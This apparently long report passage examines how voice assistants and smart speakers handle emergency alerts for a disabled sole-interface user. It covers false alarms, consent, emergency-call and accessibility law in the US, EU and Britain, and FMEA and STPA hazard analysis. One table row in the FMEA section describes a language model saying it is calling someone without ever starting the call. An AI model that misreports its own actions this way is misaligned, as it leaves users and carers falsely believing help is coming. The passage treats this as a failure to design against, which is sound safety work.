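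Trafa (2024), an official Swedish analysis, found that emergency services took an average of 14.0 minutes to respond to automatic calls and 11.9 minutes to respond to ordinary ones. This does not prove that automatic calls slow the response, because they may come more often from remote roads.

Unlike most drivers, Ruth will have nobody passing by to phone for her if she is in trouble at 2 a.m. The closest parallel on the roads is a crash that nobody sees. The RAC Foundation's *Two thirds of eCall activations are false alarms* (2025) describes one near Cardiff in 2023, in which three people died and 46 hours passed before anyone found the car. The first premise therefore applies more strongly to sole-interface users than the national averages suggest.

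The second premise is true of anyone who is unconscious and of many conscious people. *Optimization and Technical Validation of the AIDE-MOI Fall Detection Algorithm* notes that about half of older people who fall cannot get up without help, even when uninjured, and that only about 20% of those who fall use a wearable alarm.

However, some people who could ask for help choose not to. *Beyond Adoption*, a study of health technologies in use, found that pendant users sometimes did not press the button when their carers thought they should have. An automatic alert would satisfy those carers, but it could overrule a person who had decided to wait on the floor until her daughter arrived at eight. The premise justifies an alert when the assistant gets no answer, but not after a clear "no".

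The burden of a false alert depends on what happens next. With the illustrative 137 false calls per detected cardiac arrest, and Shah and Sunshine's optimistic estimate that one life is saved for every six arrests turned from unwitnessed to witnessed, there would be about 820 false calls for each life saved. At 39.5 seconds per call, they would take nine hours of a dispatcher's time, which is well worth it to save a life. But a wearer who has ignored a loud alarm for 35 seconds may not answer the dispatcher either, and sending 820 ambulances would be expensive. EENA, an association of emergency services, has asked manufacturers to consult those services before adding automatic calls, warning that such features can also lead to deaths.

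False alerts also lead people to switch the feature off. Government Technology's *Where did smartwatches in a mosh pit trigger 700 accidental emergency calls?* reports that dancing crowds at Britain's Download Festival had set off nearly 700 accidental emergency calls in previous years, and that the organisers and local police encouraged people to disable fall and crash detection. Some of those who did presumably forgot to turn it back on. Suppose each false alert has a 5% chance of making the user disable the feature permanently. After three years, 83% of users would still have it on if they got 1.2 false alerts a year, but only 40% would if they got six a year, as Ruth does.

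An alert may bring the police. In Britain, more than 95% of the eCalls that operators connect go to the police and about 2% to the ambulance service. The police share would probably be smaller for falls at home, but officers who get no answer may force the door. Ruth would then need a new lock, and the visit could seriously harm someone who fears the police.

The alert may also reach the wrong person. Suppose a relative who abuses Ruth set up her speaker and is the first contact on the list. A message that she is in distress would bring that relative to her bed or reveal that she had been trying to get help. Counts of missed falls and false alarms cannot measure this harm.

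The third premise therefore does not hold as a general rule. An assistant can still reasonably send alerts by default when the signal is strong and the user has not answered, but not for every signal or to every contact.

### Consent in advance

Apple turns fall detection on automatically for wearers aged 55 and over who have entered their age, while Google's pulse detection runs only if the wearer opts in. Requiring an opt-in respects the user's choice but leaves out everyone who never opens the settings, including people who cannot operate them.

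When the assistant is the user's only interface, it should ask by voice during installation for permission to alert someone, and ask separately for each signal. Ruth might agree to an ambulance after a fall but refuse any analysis of her voice. She should also decide who may receive her location or her door code, and be able to change her mind later without touching a screen. Until she has decided, the assistant could act only on the strongest signals, such as a smoke alarm or a hard fall followed by silence. In those cases it should call a monitoring centre or the emergency services, because she has not yet chosen which relatives to trust.

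She should make these choices in private. Otherwise, whoever installs the speaker can choose the contacts for her. Someone outside the family, such as a nurse, should offer to go through the list with her alone. Rice and colleagues consulted older wheelchair users and care partners, who wanted to be able to change who is contacted after a fall. The assistant should not notify people when she removes them from the list.

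### The order of contacts

Contacting people one at a time avoids needless ambulance journeys but takes longer. Each minute of delay lowers the chance of surviving a cardiac arrest by 6%, so giving each of three relatives a minute to answer before calling an ambulance lowers it by about 17%. The order in which the assistant contacts people should therefore depend on the signal it has detected.

| Signal | What the assistant does first | Whom it contacts |
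|---|---|---|
| Smoke alarm | Tells Ruth that it is calling | The fire service and a neighbour with a key, together |
| Hard fall or loss of pulse | Announces the call and allows 10–20 seconds to cancel | The emergency services and the nearest contact, together |
| Unanswered check-in | Asks again, louder | Her sister, then the monitoring centre if nobody accepts within two minutes |
| Strained voice or repeated failures | Asks a yes-or-no question | Her sister, if Ruth says yes or the silence is unusual |

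The runner's family reached him before the ambulance did, which is a good reason to call both at once when the signal is strong. He was outdoors, but Jansen and colleagues warn that a locked home can delay rescuers, so Ruth's contacts need a way in. Pendant services usually keep a key in a safe box by the door.

### Telling the user what was sent

Ruth should know about every alert, even if she slept through the prompt. The assistant could say, "I told your sister at 3:10 that you may have fallen. She's on her way." It should add the second sentence only after her sister has accepted the alert.

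As in a handover, the message to her sister should keep facts apart from guesses: "The speaker picked up the sound of a fall in the bedroom. Ruth hasn't answered. She may be unhurt." If Ruth then says she is fine, the assistant should tell everyone it alerted, including any ambulance crew, and let them decide whether to check on her. It should also keep a list of past alerts that she can ask to hear.

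Reading an alert aloud can endanger Ruth if the person she fears is in the room. She should be able to choose a neutral phrase in advance, such as "Your update is ready", and hear the details when she is alone.

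## What emergency-call and accessibility law requires

In the United States, a smart speaker can usually call a relative but not 911, although the law doesn't forbid it from calling 911. Emergency-call rules determine which services must connect people to an emergency call centre and what information must accompany the call. Accessibility rules determine whether people with disabilities can operate a product. Few rules of either kind cover what happens after an assistant mishears a request or loses its connection.

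### What a 911 call must carry

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American phone services, generally requires phone companies to route each 911 call to the right emergency call centre and to send the caller's location and a callback number. The FCC's *Modernizing the 911 Framework* (2026) explains why. Local authorities usually run the centres, so a call that reaches the wrong one is delayed by a transfer. The location lets a dispatcher send help to a caller who can't say where she is, and the number lets the dispatcher call back if the line drops.

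If a dispatcher can't understand Ruth, the location may be the only useful information he gets from her call. Ideally it is a *dispatchable location*, a validated street address plus details such as the flat number. The callback number helps her only if the speaker can receive the call and she can answer it hands-free.

These duties apply to landlines, mobile phones, internet telephony, satellite phones, text messaging, the phone systems of hotels and offices, and relay services for people with hearing or speech disabilities. The details differ by service. Mobile networks, for example, must carry 911 calls even from a phone whose contract has expired. A smart speaker with its own mobile connection might therefore still reach 911 after its contract expired, although the 911 centre probably could not call it back.

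Speech-to-Speech relay suits Ruth because an operator trained to understand impaired speech repeats the caller's words to the other person. Americans reach it by dialling 711, so a household should check whether its smart speaker can dial that number. The service could help Ruth talk to a pharmacist, but in an emergency she would have to reach the operator before she could reach help.

Kari's Law requires new multi-line phone systems to connect 911 calls without extra digits. The systems must also notify a front desk or another person of the call, if they can do so without new hardware or software. The FCC's *Implementing Kari's Law and Section 506 of RAY BAUM'S Act* (2019) describes the case behind the law. In 2013, Kari Hunt's estranged husband attacked and killed her in a Texas motel room. Her nine-year-old daughter tried four times to call 911, but nobody had told her that the motel's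 phones required dialing an extra 9 first.

An assistant that requires a particular phrase and a paid subscription before it connects a caller creates a similar obstacle. Kari's Law doesn't apply to a speaker in a private home. It might apply to bedside speakers in a care home if they worked as extensions of the building's phone system, because the law covers any "station equipped with dialing facilities".

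### The internet-telephony rules, applied to a speaker

In 2005 the FCC required internet phone services to support 911 if they could both make calls to the ordinary phone network and receive calls from it. In 2019 it extended the requirement to services that only place outgoing calls. These are sometimes called "one-way" services, although both people can talk once the call connects. The extension took effect in January 2021 for fixed services and a year later for those that people can move from place to place.

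The definition, in section 9.3 of the FCC's rules, has four parts. A call from Ruth's speaker to her sister's mobile can be checked against each of them:

1. The service must allow two-way conversation in real time. Ruth and her sister can talk to each other, so it does.
2. It must need a broadband connection at the user's location. The speaker uses the router in Ruth's home.
3. It must need equipment that works with the internet protocol, as a smart speaker does.
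4. It must let users generally call numbers on the public telephone network. A speaker that can ring almost any American landline or mobile passes. One that can ring only other speakers, or people with the same app, does not.

This wording appears to cover the calling services on Amazon's and Google's speakers, even if those services can't receive ordinary phone calls. The provider would have to connect 911 calls, send the caller's location and callback number, and tell customers when the service may not work, such as during a power cut.

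The FCC, however, does not treat the matter as settled. In the 2026 document, it asks whether a device that can call ordinary ten-digit numbers should have to enable 911, which suggests it doesn't think its existing rules already require this of every such device. A company could also argue that its speaker is only an accessory to someone else's phone service, or that it doesn't let users "generally" call the network because it blocks several kinds of number. The wording favours coverage, but it would be rash to tell Ruth that the maker of her speaker is breaking the law.

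Apple's HomePod places calls through an iPhone, so the mobile network's 911 duties apply to the call. Those duties don't help if the iPhone is out of range or has a flat battery.

### Why people think the rules forbid these calls

FCC rules require a covered service to supply a location and a callback number with a 911 call. The usual explanation for why speakers lack 911 calling is that the rules prohibit it because a speaker can't supply this information, but the rules don't forbid anyone to build a speaker that can.

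A company that hasn't met the conditions has a sensible reason to block 911, since a call with an old address could send an ambulance to the wrong house. But blocking 911 is the company's decision, and it doesn't satisfy the rule either if the service is covered, because the rule requires the provider to connect the call.

The missing information is also less of an obstacle than it seems. A bedside speaker rarely moves, and Amazon already collects an emergency address for Alexa Emergency Assist, whose agents can call the Echo back. Amazon would still have to route the call to the right public emergency call centre and keep the address current, as phone companies have done for internet telephony for two decades.

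### The four-factor test of 2003

The FCC can extend its rules to services they don't yet cover. Since 2003 it has used a four-factor test to decide when to do so, though it may consider other factors. A speaker that can call ordinary phone numbers meets the first and last factors reasonably well, but whether it meets the other two is debatable.

| Factor | How it applies to such a speaker |
|---|---|
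| Real-time, two-way voice connected to the public telephone network | Met when the speaker calls an ordinary number, but not when it calls another speaker |
| Customers reasonably expect to reach 911 | Disputed, because the speaker makes phone calls but its maker warns that it can't call 911 |
| The service competes with ordinary mobile or landline service | Weak for most owners, who also have a phone |
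| Supporting 911 with location and callback is technically and operationally feasible | Likely in a fixed home, harder in a car or during a power cut |

Consumer expectations are an unreliable test of whether a service must support 911, because a company could refuse to connect 911 calls for years and then argue that nobody expected it to. When the FCC extended its 911 rules to outgoing-only services in 2019, it declined to use that test. It remarked that consumers' low expectations were unsurprising, since no rule had required those services to support 911.

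In 2003 the FCC only urged companies that sold in-car communication services to warn customers about their limited emergency functions. By 2005 it was more sceptical of warnings, noting that those on internet phone companies' websites and in their terms of service might not have changed what many customers expected. A warning in an app is even less useful to someone who can't open the app, like Ruth, who may first learn of the limit when she asks for 911.

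The competition factor also works against her. It measures whether a service replaces an ordinary phone for customers in general, and most speaker owners would pick up their mobile in an emergency, but a sole-interface user has only the speaker. The FCC has already departed from the four-factor test for a similar reason. It required mobile carriers and some messaging services to support texts to 911 because of the value to millions of people with hearing or speech disabilities and to anyone for whom a voice call would be dangerous or impossible.

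The feasibility factor can lead to a partial duty. When the FCC brought satellite phones under the rules in 2003, full 911 service was too difficult, so it required the companies to run call centres that could pass emergencies on. The FCC considered technical limits, costs and the small number of users, and intended the arrangement to be temporary. A speaker company could meet a similar duty with agents like Emergency Assist's. It would then have to offer them to everyone with the calling service, and the agents would need a way to send help to a caller they couldn't understand.

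The FCC was more lenient with cars. It found in 2003 that the standard in-car services didn't compete with mobile phones because they offered no voice calls over the public network. It also accepted that the time needed to develop full 911 support would disrupt the long cycle of designing, testing and building cars. Neither reason fits a modern assistant well, since it can place ordinary calls and its maker can update it over the internet. The second reason still partly applies to hardware that an update can't add, such as a battery or a backup mobile connection.

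### The FCC's 2026 draft inquiry

The FCC published *Modernizing the 911 Framework* on 9 September 2026 as a draft for its 30 September meeting. *FCC Rolls Back Environmental Reviews to Speed Wireless Deployments* (Neenan, 2026) opens with the 30 September votes on environmental reviews, satellite spectrum and ultra-wideband devices, but not with one on 911, so adoption is unconfirmed. According to the draft, it is not an official action and may change. The draft set deadlines of 16 November for comments and 15 December for replies.

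The FCC uses a notice of inquiry to gather evidence, so even adopting one would not require anything of a speaker company. The agency would normally have to propose specific rules next, take comments on them, and vote again.

The draft places virtual assistants and smart speakers among the products that can carry conversations much like a phone call but typically offer limited or no access to 911. It warns that some users of calling apps may wrongly assume they can reach 911, even if the provider has told them they can't. It is more cautious about devices, noting that products with similar abilities can differ markedly in emergency access and asking what people expect of a virtual assistant.

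Several of its questions could change which assistants the rules cover. The FCC doubts whether a connection to the public telephone network is still a useful criterion, now that so many calls travel entirely over the internet. It suggests looking instead at whether a service can reach all or nearly all American phone numbers. It also asks how to treat a service that limits how many numbers a user can call. If such services were exempt, a company could escape the duty by restricting calls to a list of contacts.

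The rules could also extend to alerts that watches and cars send automatically, if the FCC decided that a person need not actively start the communication. The draft notes that such alerts can save lives and that false ones take up emergency centres' time, but it proposes no standard for detecting an emergency or cancelling a call.

The FCC also asks how much of the result a provider controls. A voice call to 911 might depend on the smart speaker's software, a cloud recogniser, a wholesale phone company and the home's broadband. One option in the draft is a common baseline of location, callback number and correct routing for all providers. This would help users whose devices are now outside the rules, but all three items concern a call that has already started. The baseline would not help if the speaker misheard "call 911" as a request to call someone else.

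The FCC may have trouble regulating what happens before a call is placed. Some of its powers come from statutes about 911, and others depend on its general authority over communication by wire and radio, including the equipment used for it. In a 2005 case cited in the draft, a federal appeals court read that general authority narrowly, holding that the FCC could regulate equipment for receiving television broadcasts only while the equipment was receiving them. By analogy, the FCC might be able to regulate a speaker while it is placing a call, but not the wake-word detector and speech recogniser that determine whether it places one. Congress could settle this by giving the FCC explicit authority.

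### Reliable networks and video calls

American law does regulate failure further along the path. Next Generation 911 is the internet-based network that is replacing the old emergency-call system state by state. On 25 June 2026 the FCC (2026) updated its reliability standards to suit the new networks and required providers to report whether their systems work with one another. All three commissioners approved the order, *Facilitating Implementation of Next Generation 911 Services (NG911)* (2026). The rules took effect on 10 August, according to an FCC notice (2026), except for some reporting duties that first needed review by the White House budget office.

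The rules bind companies that operate critical parts of the emergency network (News From The States, *FCC adopts new rules as states transition to Next Generation 911*, 2026). These companies carry calls between phone companies and emergency centres. The rules don't cover a company that makes speakers unless it also runs such a network. For Ruth, the rules make a call more likely to arrive once a phone company has accepted it, but they don't change how her spoken request reaches the phone company.

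The new networks can be sturdier than the old ones. North Carolina officials quoted in the FCC's draft had no reports of undelivered 911 calls during Hurricane Helene in 2024, and said the storm would have destroyed the older equipment. That count can't include people who had no working device to call from. Britain's telecare users lost protection in a move to digital lines, so the outcome evidently depends on more than the technology.

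In the same decision, the FCC asked how emergency centres could add *direct video calling*, which lets a deaf person sign to a call-taker who knows sign language instead of going through an interpreter. Comments closed on 10 August and replies on 8 September, according to the Southeast ADA Center's *FCC Announces Due Dates for Comments on Direct Video Calling* (2026). Video could also help Ruth, because a call-taker could see her struggling for breath without having to understand her words, and she could answer questions by nodding. But the consultation is about what the centres can receive, so it would not oblige a company to put a camera in a speaker or to let Ruth start a video call by voice.

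### American accessibility law

A separate American statute, the Twenty-First Century Communications and Video Accessibility Act of 2010, requires equipment and software for internet calls and electronic messages to be accessible to people with disabilities, unless the company can show that this isn't achievable with reasonable effort and expense. Under the FCC's rules, accessibility includes at least one way to operate the product without speech, and ways to operate it with limited dexterity, reach or strength.

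This law plausibly covers a smart speaker's calling function, but it does not cover the timers or radio. A company could try to satisfy the rule on speech with an app and the rule on dexterity with voice control. Each would work for somebody with only that impairment. Ruth has both, so the app is useless to her and voice control works only some of the time. A head switch connected to the speaker would help her much more, but a company using a checklist that takes one impairment at a time may not notice that the switch is missing.

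### The European Union

The main European Union laws on emergency calls and accessibility are the European Electronic Communications Code of 2018, which governs emergency access, and the European Accessibility Act of 2019, which governs the design of products and services. Both are directives, so each member state writes them into its own law and enforces them.

Article 109 of the Code applies to services that let people call numbers in a national or international numbering plan, even if those services can't receive calls. These services must provide free access to emergency services through 112, the European emergency number, and route calls to the most suitable centre. The centre must also receive the caller's location. People with disabilities are entitled to equivalent access. An assistant that can call ordinary European phone numbers therefore appears to fall within the article, while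 one that only connects users of the same app does not.

Article 108 requires providers of voice communications services to take all necessary measures to ensure uninterrupted access to emergency services. But the Code defines a voice communications service as one for both making and receiving calls. A speaker company with an outgoing-only service could therefore have a duty to connect 112 but no duty under Article 108 to keep that connection working, even for a user who has no other phone.

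The Accessibility Act has applied since 28 June 2025. Its list of products includes consumer equipment with interactive computing capability that people use for electronic communications. The list doesn't name smart speakers, but a new one that makes calls plausibly qualifies. Speakers that reached the market before that date don't have to comply, so Ruth's could be exempt for as long as it lasts.

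A product covered by the Act must offer alternatives to spoken input if it uses speech, and alternatives to fine motor control if it needs manual control. Communication services must also provide real-time text, which appears on the other person's screen as the user types. Emergency centres will have to answer 112 calls by the same means the caller used, though member states may postpone that duty until June 2027. Companies can avoid a requirement that would fundamentally change the product or impose a disproportionate burden, but they have to document their reasons.

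EN 301 549, the European accessibility standard for digital products, contains the technical detail. It isn't a law, but public buyers use it in contracts, and the standards bodies have been revising it to support the European Accessibility Act. The 2021 version requires devices with two-way voice calls to offer real-time text too, unless that would need additional input or output hardware, so a speaker without a screen can be exempt.

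The same version also requires a device that speaks to its users and has no usable screen to identify and describe in speech any mistake it detects in their input. For purchases and other legal commitments, software must let users reverse, check or confirm what they submit. These are among the few provisions that cover what an assistant does after something goes wrong. The rule on describing mistakes applies only when the device detects one, so it doesn't cover a speaker that misses the wake word or fluently answers the wrong question without noticing.

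### Britain

British rules on emergency calls resemble the European ones because Britain implemented the same Code before its departure from the EU took full effect. Since 2008, Ofcom has required internet phone services that can call ordinary British numbers to provide access to 999, even if they only place outgoing calls. The United States began requiring emergency access from outgoing-only services more than a decade later.

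General Condition A3.2(b) requires providers to take all necessary measures to ensure uninterrupted access to emergency organisations as part of the voice services they offer. This duty covers failures, and Ofcom's one-hour rule makes it measurable for power cuts.

The condition binds the company that provides the phone service. A company that supplies a router battery may therefore have complied even if Ruth's speaker stops working. The condition would apply to an assistant company only if its own calling function counted as a voice service. The Virgin Media decision did not settle whether such a function counts.

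The Accessibility Act doesn't apply in Great Britain, but the Equality Act 2010 requires service providers there to make reasonable adjustments for disabled people, and to plan for them in advance. A company that runs a cloud assistant provides a service, so Ruth could argue that the company should give her more time to answer or let her return to an older version by voice. It is much less clear that the duty covers the design of a physical product, and a court would have to weigh the cost of an adjustment when deciding whether it is reasonable. The remedy is also slow, since Ruth would have to bring a claim after the assistant had failed her.

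### Guidance for people with cognitive disabilities

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which develops web standards, has published the most direct advice on recovering from errors in a voice system. The advice comes from its work on cognitive accessibility and mostly concerns automated phone menus. Long menus are hard for people who can't hold several options in memory, and short time limits are hard for people who need time to find a word.

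The guidance recommends simple words, few choices, pauses between them and more time to respond. If the user doesn't respond as expected, the system should give progressively more help instead of repeating the same prompt. An error should lead the user to a person rather than end the call or open a more complicated menu. The user should also be able to reach a person at any time through a familiar command, such as pressing 0.

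Most of this transfers well to an assistant. The phrase "Get me a person" could replace the 0 key, provided that the speech recogniser can reliably detect it from that user. Progressively longer help needs more care, because a longer explanation may strain the memory of a person with dementia. When such a user needs more help, the assistant should therefore ask an easier question instead of explaining at greater length.

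The guidance has no legal force of its own, and it relies on a person being available to answer. A regulator writing a rule about failure could still borrow from it, because a tester can check whether an error ends the conversation or leads to someone who can help.

### Whether the duties should extend to assistants

Supporters of a 911 duty for assistants can point to people like Todd Neva and the women on the floor, who used an Echo because nothing else was within reach. A device that can call a sister but not an ambulance is also confusing in an emergency. Few people in trouble will remember how the legal status of their devices differs, and the FCC's 2019 order quoted a commenter who called it unreasonable to expect callers to remember such differences.

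The most common objection is that speakers would flood emergency centres with false calls. Suppose that 50 million American homes had the feature and each made one false call every 20 years. The centres would receive 2.5 million extra calls a year. At 39.5 seconds each, the figure for invalid eCalls in Finland, these would take up about 27,000 hours of call-takers' time. If the centres sent a crew out for 2% of the calls, crews would also make 50,000 wasted journeys. All these numbers except the Finnish one are invented, but they show why the objection deserves an answer.

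The number of false calls depends largely on who has the feature on. If only a million households that depended on a speaker enabled it, the same error rate would produce 50,000 false calls and 1,000 wasted journeys. A cancel window would reduce both. But the women who fell would probably not have enabled the feature beforehand. A company could instead leave it on for everybody but require a phrase that a television is unlikely to produce, and offer a different phrase or a switch to users whose speech the recogniser can't handle.

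Cost is a weaker objection for the largest companies, which already run calling services and collect addresses, than for a small firm that makes an eye-gaze controller or a speaker for disabled people. The small firm might leave out calling altogether if it had to meet every duty of a national phone company. A shared call centre, like the one the FCC accepted for satellite phones, would make those duties easier to meet.

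Withdrawal is the objection that should worry Ruth most. A duty that depends on being able to call ordinary numbers gives companies a way out, which is to remove ordinary calls. Suppose calls to her sister solve five urgent problems a year, and 911 would solve one more. If every problem counted equally, the new duty would help her only if the chance $q$ that the company withdrew all calling satisfied

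$$6(1-q) > 5,$$

which means that $q$ would have to be below about 17%. If the problem that needed 911 mattered as much as ten others, the left side would be $15(1-q)$ and the duty would be worth having at any $q$ below about 67%. The case for a duty therefore depends heavily on how often a relative or a monitoring centre could have dealt with the emergency.

A regulator could reduce the risk that companies withdraw calling by phasing the duty in, accepting a call centre at first, and requiring notice and a tested replacement before a company removes calling from people who depend on it.

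None of this would guarantee that the assistant understands the request. A smart speaker could connect people with clear speech to 911 every time and Ruth only one time in three, and still have the feature that the law required. A narrower duty would address this directly. Whenever an assistant recognised a possible request for emergency help that it couldn't carry out, it would have to say so aloud and offer a way to reach a person from the same device. This would add no false calls to 911 and give companies little reason to withdraw features. It would not cover requests that the assistant fails to notice, but no rule about its replies could.

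## How to find the failures in advance

Because the law says little about what happens before a call connects, the company and the household have to look for weak points themselves. Engineers call this *hazard analysis*, and two methods suit an assistant well. In failure mode and effects analysis, a team goes through the parts one by one and works out what happens when each fails. In system-theoretic process analysis, the team starts from an important action, such as placing a call, and works out when that action would be dangerous even if every part is working.

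### Failure mode and effects analysis

A team doing *failure mode and effects analysis* (FMEA) records how each part could fail (the failure mode), why it would fail (the cause) and what would happen as a result (the effect). In a drill press example from Quality Digest (2020), a careless worker sets a piece of metal crookedly (the cause), so the metal does not touch its guides (the failure mode) and the holes are drilled in the wrong places (the effect). In Ruth's bedroom, a visitor looking for the volume control might press the microphone button (the cause). The microphone would then pick up nothing (the failure mode), and nobody would hear Ruth call (the effect).

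The car industry's current handbook divides the work into seven steps. The team sets the scope, breaks the system into parts, states what each part is for, lists the failures, rates the risks, reduces them and records the result. If the team sets the scope as "the speaker", it will leave out the router, the subscription and the sister's phone. A better scope is "When Ruth asks for help at night, somebody who can act finds out."

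| What fails | What Ruth experiences | How anyone else would notice | What the assistant should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| The speaker misses the wake word | Silence | They wouldn't, unless someone checks when it last understood her | Accept the help phrase without a wake word, and accept a head switch |
| The recogniser takes the help phrase for a music request | Music, which may drown out her next attempt | The log shows an odd song, probably the next day | Lower the music when she makes a sound, and ask whether she needs help |
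| The speaker gives its reply too quietly | She can't tell whether a call is going through | A carer might hear it on a visit | Use a minimum volume for anything about a call for help |
| The router loses its connection | Most requests stop working | The monitoring centre misses several signals | Announce the fault and switch to a degraded mode that needs no broadband |
| The subscription lapses | The help phrase no longer reaches an agent | The account holder gets an email | Warn Ruth and her sister weeks ahead, and call a contact instead |
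| The sister's number is out of date | A stranger or a recorded message answers | Only a test call would show it | Call the next contact if nobody accepts the request |
| A visitor switches off the microphone | Silence, and a red lamp that she may not see | The supervision signal reports it | Say so aloud at once, while the visitor is still there |
| The sister's voicemail answers | A recorded greeting | The sister sees a missed call in the morning | Ask for a key press, and call the next contact if none comes |
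| The language model announces a call but never starts one | "I'm calling your sister", then silence | The phone service has no record of a call | Announce a call only after the phone service confirms it |
| The power fails | The lamp and the speaker go off | The monitoring centre misses several signals | Run on a battery and keep only the help phrase |

The third column is often the hardest to fill in. An honest team will find several failures that nobody would notice until Ruth needed help. The car industry has added a supplement to its method to deal with this problem. AIAG's *(FMEA) Failure Mode & Effects Analysis* lists the supplement as "Monitoring and System Response", and it covers how a product detects a fault during use and what the product does next.

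### Rating the risks

A company can't fix everything at once, so it needs an order. The traditional method gives each failure three ratings from 1 to 10, where 10 is worst, and multiplies them:

$$\text{RPN} = S \times O \times D$$

$S$ is the severity of the effect, $O$ is how often the failure occurs, and $D$ is how hard it is to detect before it does harm. Their product is the *risk priority number* (RPN). The table below uses invented numbers to rate five failures, both for someone with a phone within reach and for Ruth.

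| Failure | Person with a phone | Ruth |
|---|---|---|
| A visitor switches off the microphone | 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 | 10 × 2 × 8 = 160 |
| The sister's number is out of date | 2 × 2 × 5 = 20 | 9 × 2 × 9 = 162 |
| The router loses its connection | 3 × 5 × 2 = 30 | 9 × 5 × 4 = 180 |
| The reply is too quiet | 2 × 6 × 2 = 24 | 7 × 6 × 7 = 294 |
| The assistant plays the wrong song | 2 × 8 × 1 = 16 | 2 × 8 × 1 = 16 |

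The failures happen equally often in both homes. Their severity differs because the first person can pick up the phone, and detection differs because that person can walk over and look at the speaker. A team that considered only this person would rank the muted microphone last, below playing the wrong song.

The team should rate each failure for the worst-placed person who is likely to use the product, because an average over customers would hide how severe the failure is for that person. If one customer in a hundred is in Ruth's position, the average severity of a muted microphone is $0.99 \times 2 + 0.01 \times 10 = 2.08$, although it is a 10 for her. Ratings made this way would still separate minor failures from dangerous ones, since the wrong song is a 2 even for Ruth. The team can then order the dangerous failures by how likely and how hidden they are.

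Severity scales from other products need the same care. *Safety Assessment Review of a Dressing Assistance Robot* (Delgado Bellamy, Chance and colleagues, 2021) used a scale that ranks "annoyance", which covers a user who has to wait or gets distracted, below a trivial injury. That is reasonable for someone waiting for a jacket, but waiting could kill Ruth if she is struggling to breathe.

Multiplying the ratings is also flawed because they are only ranks. A severity of 10 is worse than a severity of 2, but not necessarily five times worse, so the product has no clear meaning. In Ruth's column, the muted microphone is the only failure with a severity of 10, yet it comes fourth, well behind the quiet reply. A rare failure that could kill her might score $10 \times 2 \times 6 = 120$, the same as a daily nuisance rated $2 \times 10 \times 6$. Quality Digest gives a similar example of two failures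 with an RPN of 240 each, one that could kill a customer and one that is a minor annoyance. However, the older car-industry method also required attention to any failure with a severity of 9 or 10, whatever its RPN.

The handbook that the American and German car-industry bodies published together in 2019 replaced the RPN with *Action Priority*, according to VDA QMC's *AIAG and VDA-FMEA-Handbook* (2023). The team looks up the severity, occurrence and detection ratings in a table that gives a priority of high, medium or low, with the most weight on severity and the least on detection. If a failure has high priority, the team has to recommend an improvement or write down why the current protection is good enough, according to *FMEA AP (Action Priority)*, a guide by the software vendor Relyence. SAE International (2021) added the method to its own FMEA standard. The RPN is still used elsewhere,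 including in *Data-driven FMEA approach for hazard identification and risk evaluation in digital health*.

Action Priority still depends on honest ratings. A failure that could kill and nobody could detect gets a low priority if its occurrence is rated 1, meaning it physically cannot happen. An engineer can justify a 1 for a plug that fits only one way round, but hardly for software that changes with every update. In the handbook's tables for manufacturing, inspection by a person can't be rated better than 6 for detection. By that standard, "the carer would notice" is weak protection, even if the carer is conscientious.

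### When one fault disables several paths

Engineers doing FMEA usually consider one failure at a time. For each row, they may write that Ruth can use another path but not check whether the same fault has disabled it too. A *common-cause failure* is one fault that disables several supposedly independent paths at once. Rausand and Lundteigen warn in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)* that such failures can undo the benefit of redundancy.

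Suppose Ruth has two speakers and each fails to get a call through 1% of the time. If the failures are independent, both speakers fail together with probability $0.01 \times 0.01$, or once in 10,000 attempts. Now suppose that a shared cause, such as the router, accounts for a fraction $\beta$ of each speaker's failures. If $q$ is the failure rate of one speaker, the chance that both fail is roughly

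$$\beta q + \big((1-\beta)q\big)^2.$$

With $\beta = 0.5$ this is $0.005 + 0.000025$, or about one in 200. The second speaker only halves Ruth's risk, when the household might have expected it to cut the risk a hundredfold. Even $\beta = 0.01$ roughly doubles the risk compared with independent failures, to about one in 5,000. With $\beta = 0.5$, a third speaker on the same router barely helps, because the chance that all three fail is still about one in 200.

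The *beta-factor model* assumes that a shared cause disables every path in the group, as PTC's *Beta Factor Model* explains. This is slightly pessimistic, since a faulty router might drop one call and carry the next.

The easiest way to look for shared causes is to list what each path needs. In this table, "shared" means that the path depends on the same item as the main assistant.

| Way to call for help | Microphone | Recogniser | Router | Account |
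|---|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant calls her sister | Shared | Shared | Shared | Shared |
| The assistant calls a paid emergency agent | Shared | Shared | Shared | Shared |
| A second speaker of the same make | Its own | Shared | Shared | Shared |
| A help phrase over the mobile network | Shared | Its own | Not needed | Not needed |
| A head switch on a telecare alarm with a SIM card | Not needed | Not needed | Not needed | Not needed |

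Calls to the sister and the emergency agent follow a single path until they leave the house, though a household might count them as two. Only the head switch avoids all four shared causes, but it needs a mobile signal and may still share a wall socket with the speaker.

The emergency itself can be the shared cause. If Ruth is short of breath, her speech may become too faint for any recogniser, so every spoken path fails just when she needs one. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes a similar problem on an aircraft. A ventilation system was supposed to remove the smoke if a battery malfunctioned, but the malfunction also cut the system's power. The battery's manufacturer had expected cells to vent once in 10 million flight hours, but two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013.

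Hidden faults count as well. The US nuclear regulator, the NRC, defines common-cause events to include defects that would have made the parts fail when needed. If the SIM card in Ruth's alarm expired in spring and the siren's battery died in summer, she has lost two fallbacks even though nothing has visibly gone wrong. Both faults may have a common cause, such as a skipped yearly check.

### When no part is broken

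Leveson and Thomas also describe a day when the car ferries in Washington State came to a standstill. A local rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved while the engine was off. When the ferries moved with rental cars on board, the devices worked as designed and disabled the cars, so nobody could drive them off.

Ruth's call could fail in the same way. Her speaker hides its number, her sister's phone silences unknown callers at night, and voicemail picks up promptly, so the speaker reports that the call has connected. An engineer who examined each product separately would find no fault.

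*System-theoretic process analysis* (STPA) is a method for finding such cases. The team first names the losses it wants to prevent and the hazards that lead to them. It then draws who or what controls what, which commands they give and what feedback they get. Ruth controls the assistant by voice, the assistant controls the phone service, and the phone service reports back whether the line has connected. For each command, the team then works out when it would be unsafe, using four questions. Applied to "place a call for help", they could give these answers:

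- **When is it dangerous not to place the call?** Ruth is choking and has managed to say the help phrase once. The recogniser correctly reports low confidence, so the assistant follows its rules and asks her to say "yes". She can't.
- **When is it dangerous to place it?** Ruth is already talking to her sister when the assistant detects the word "help" and calls the monitoring centre. The new call cuts off the old one. The assistant might also call the wrong person, such as a relative she fears.
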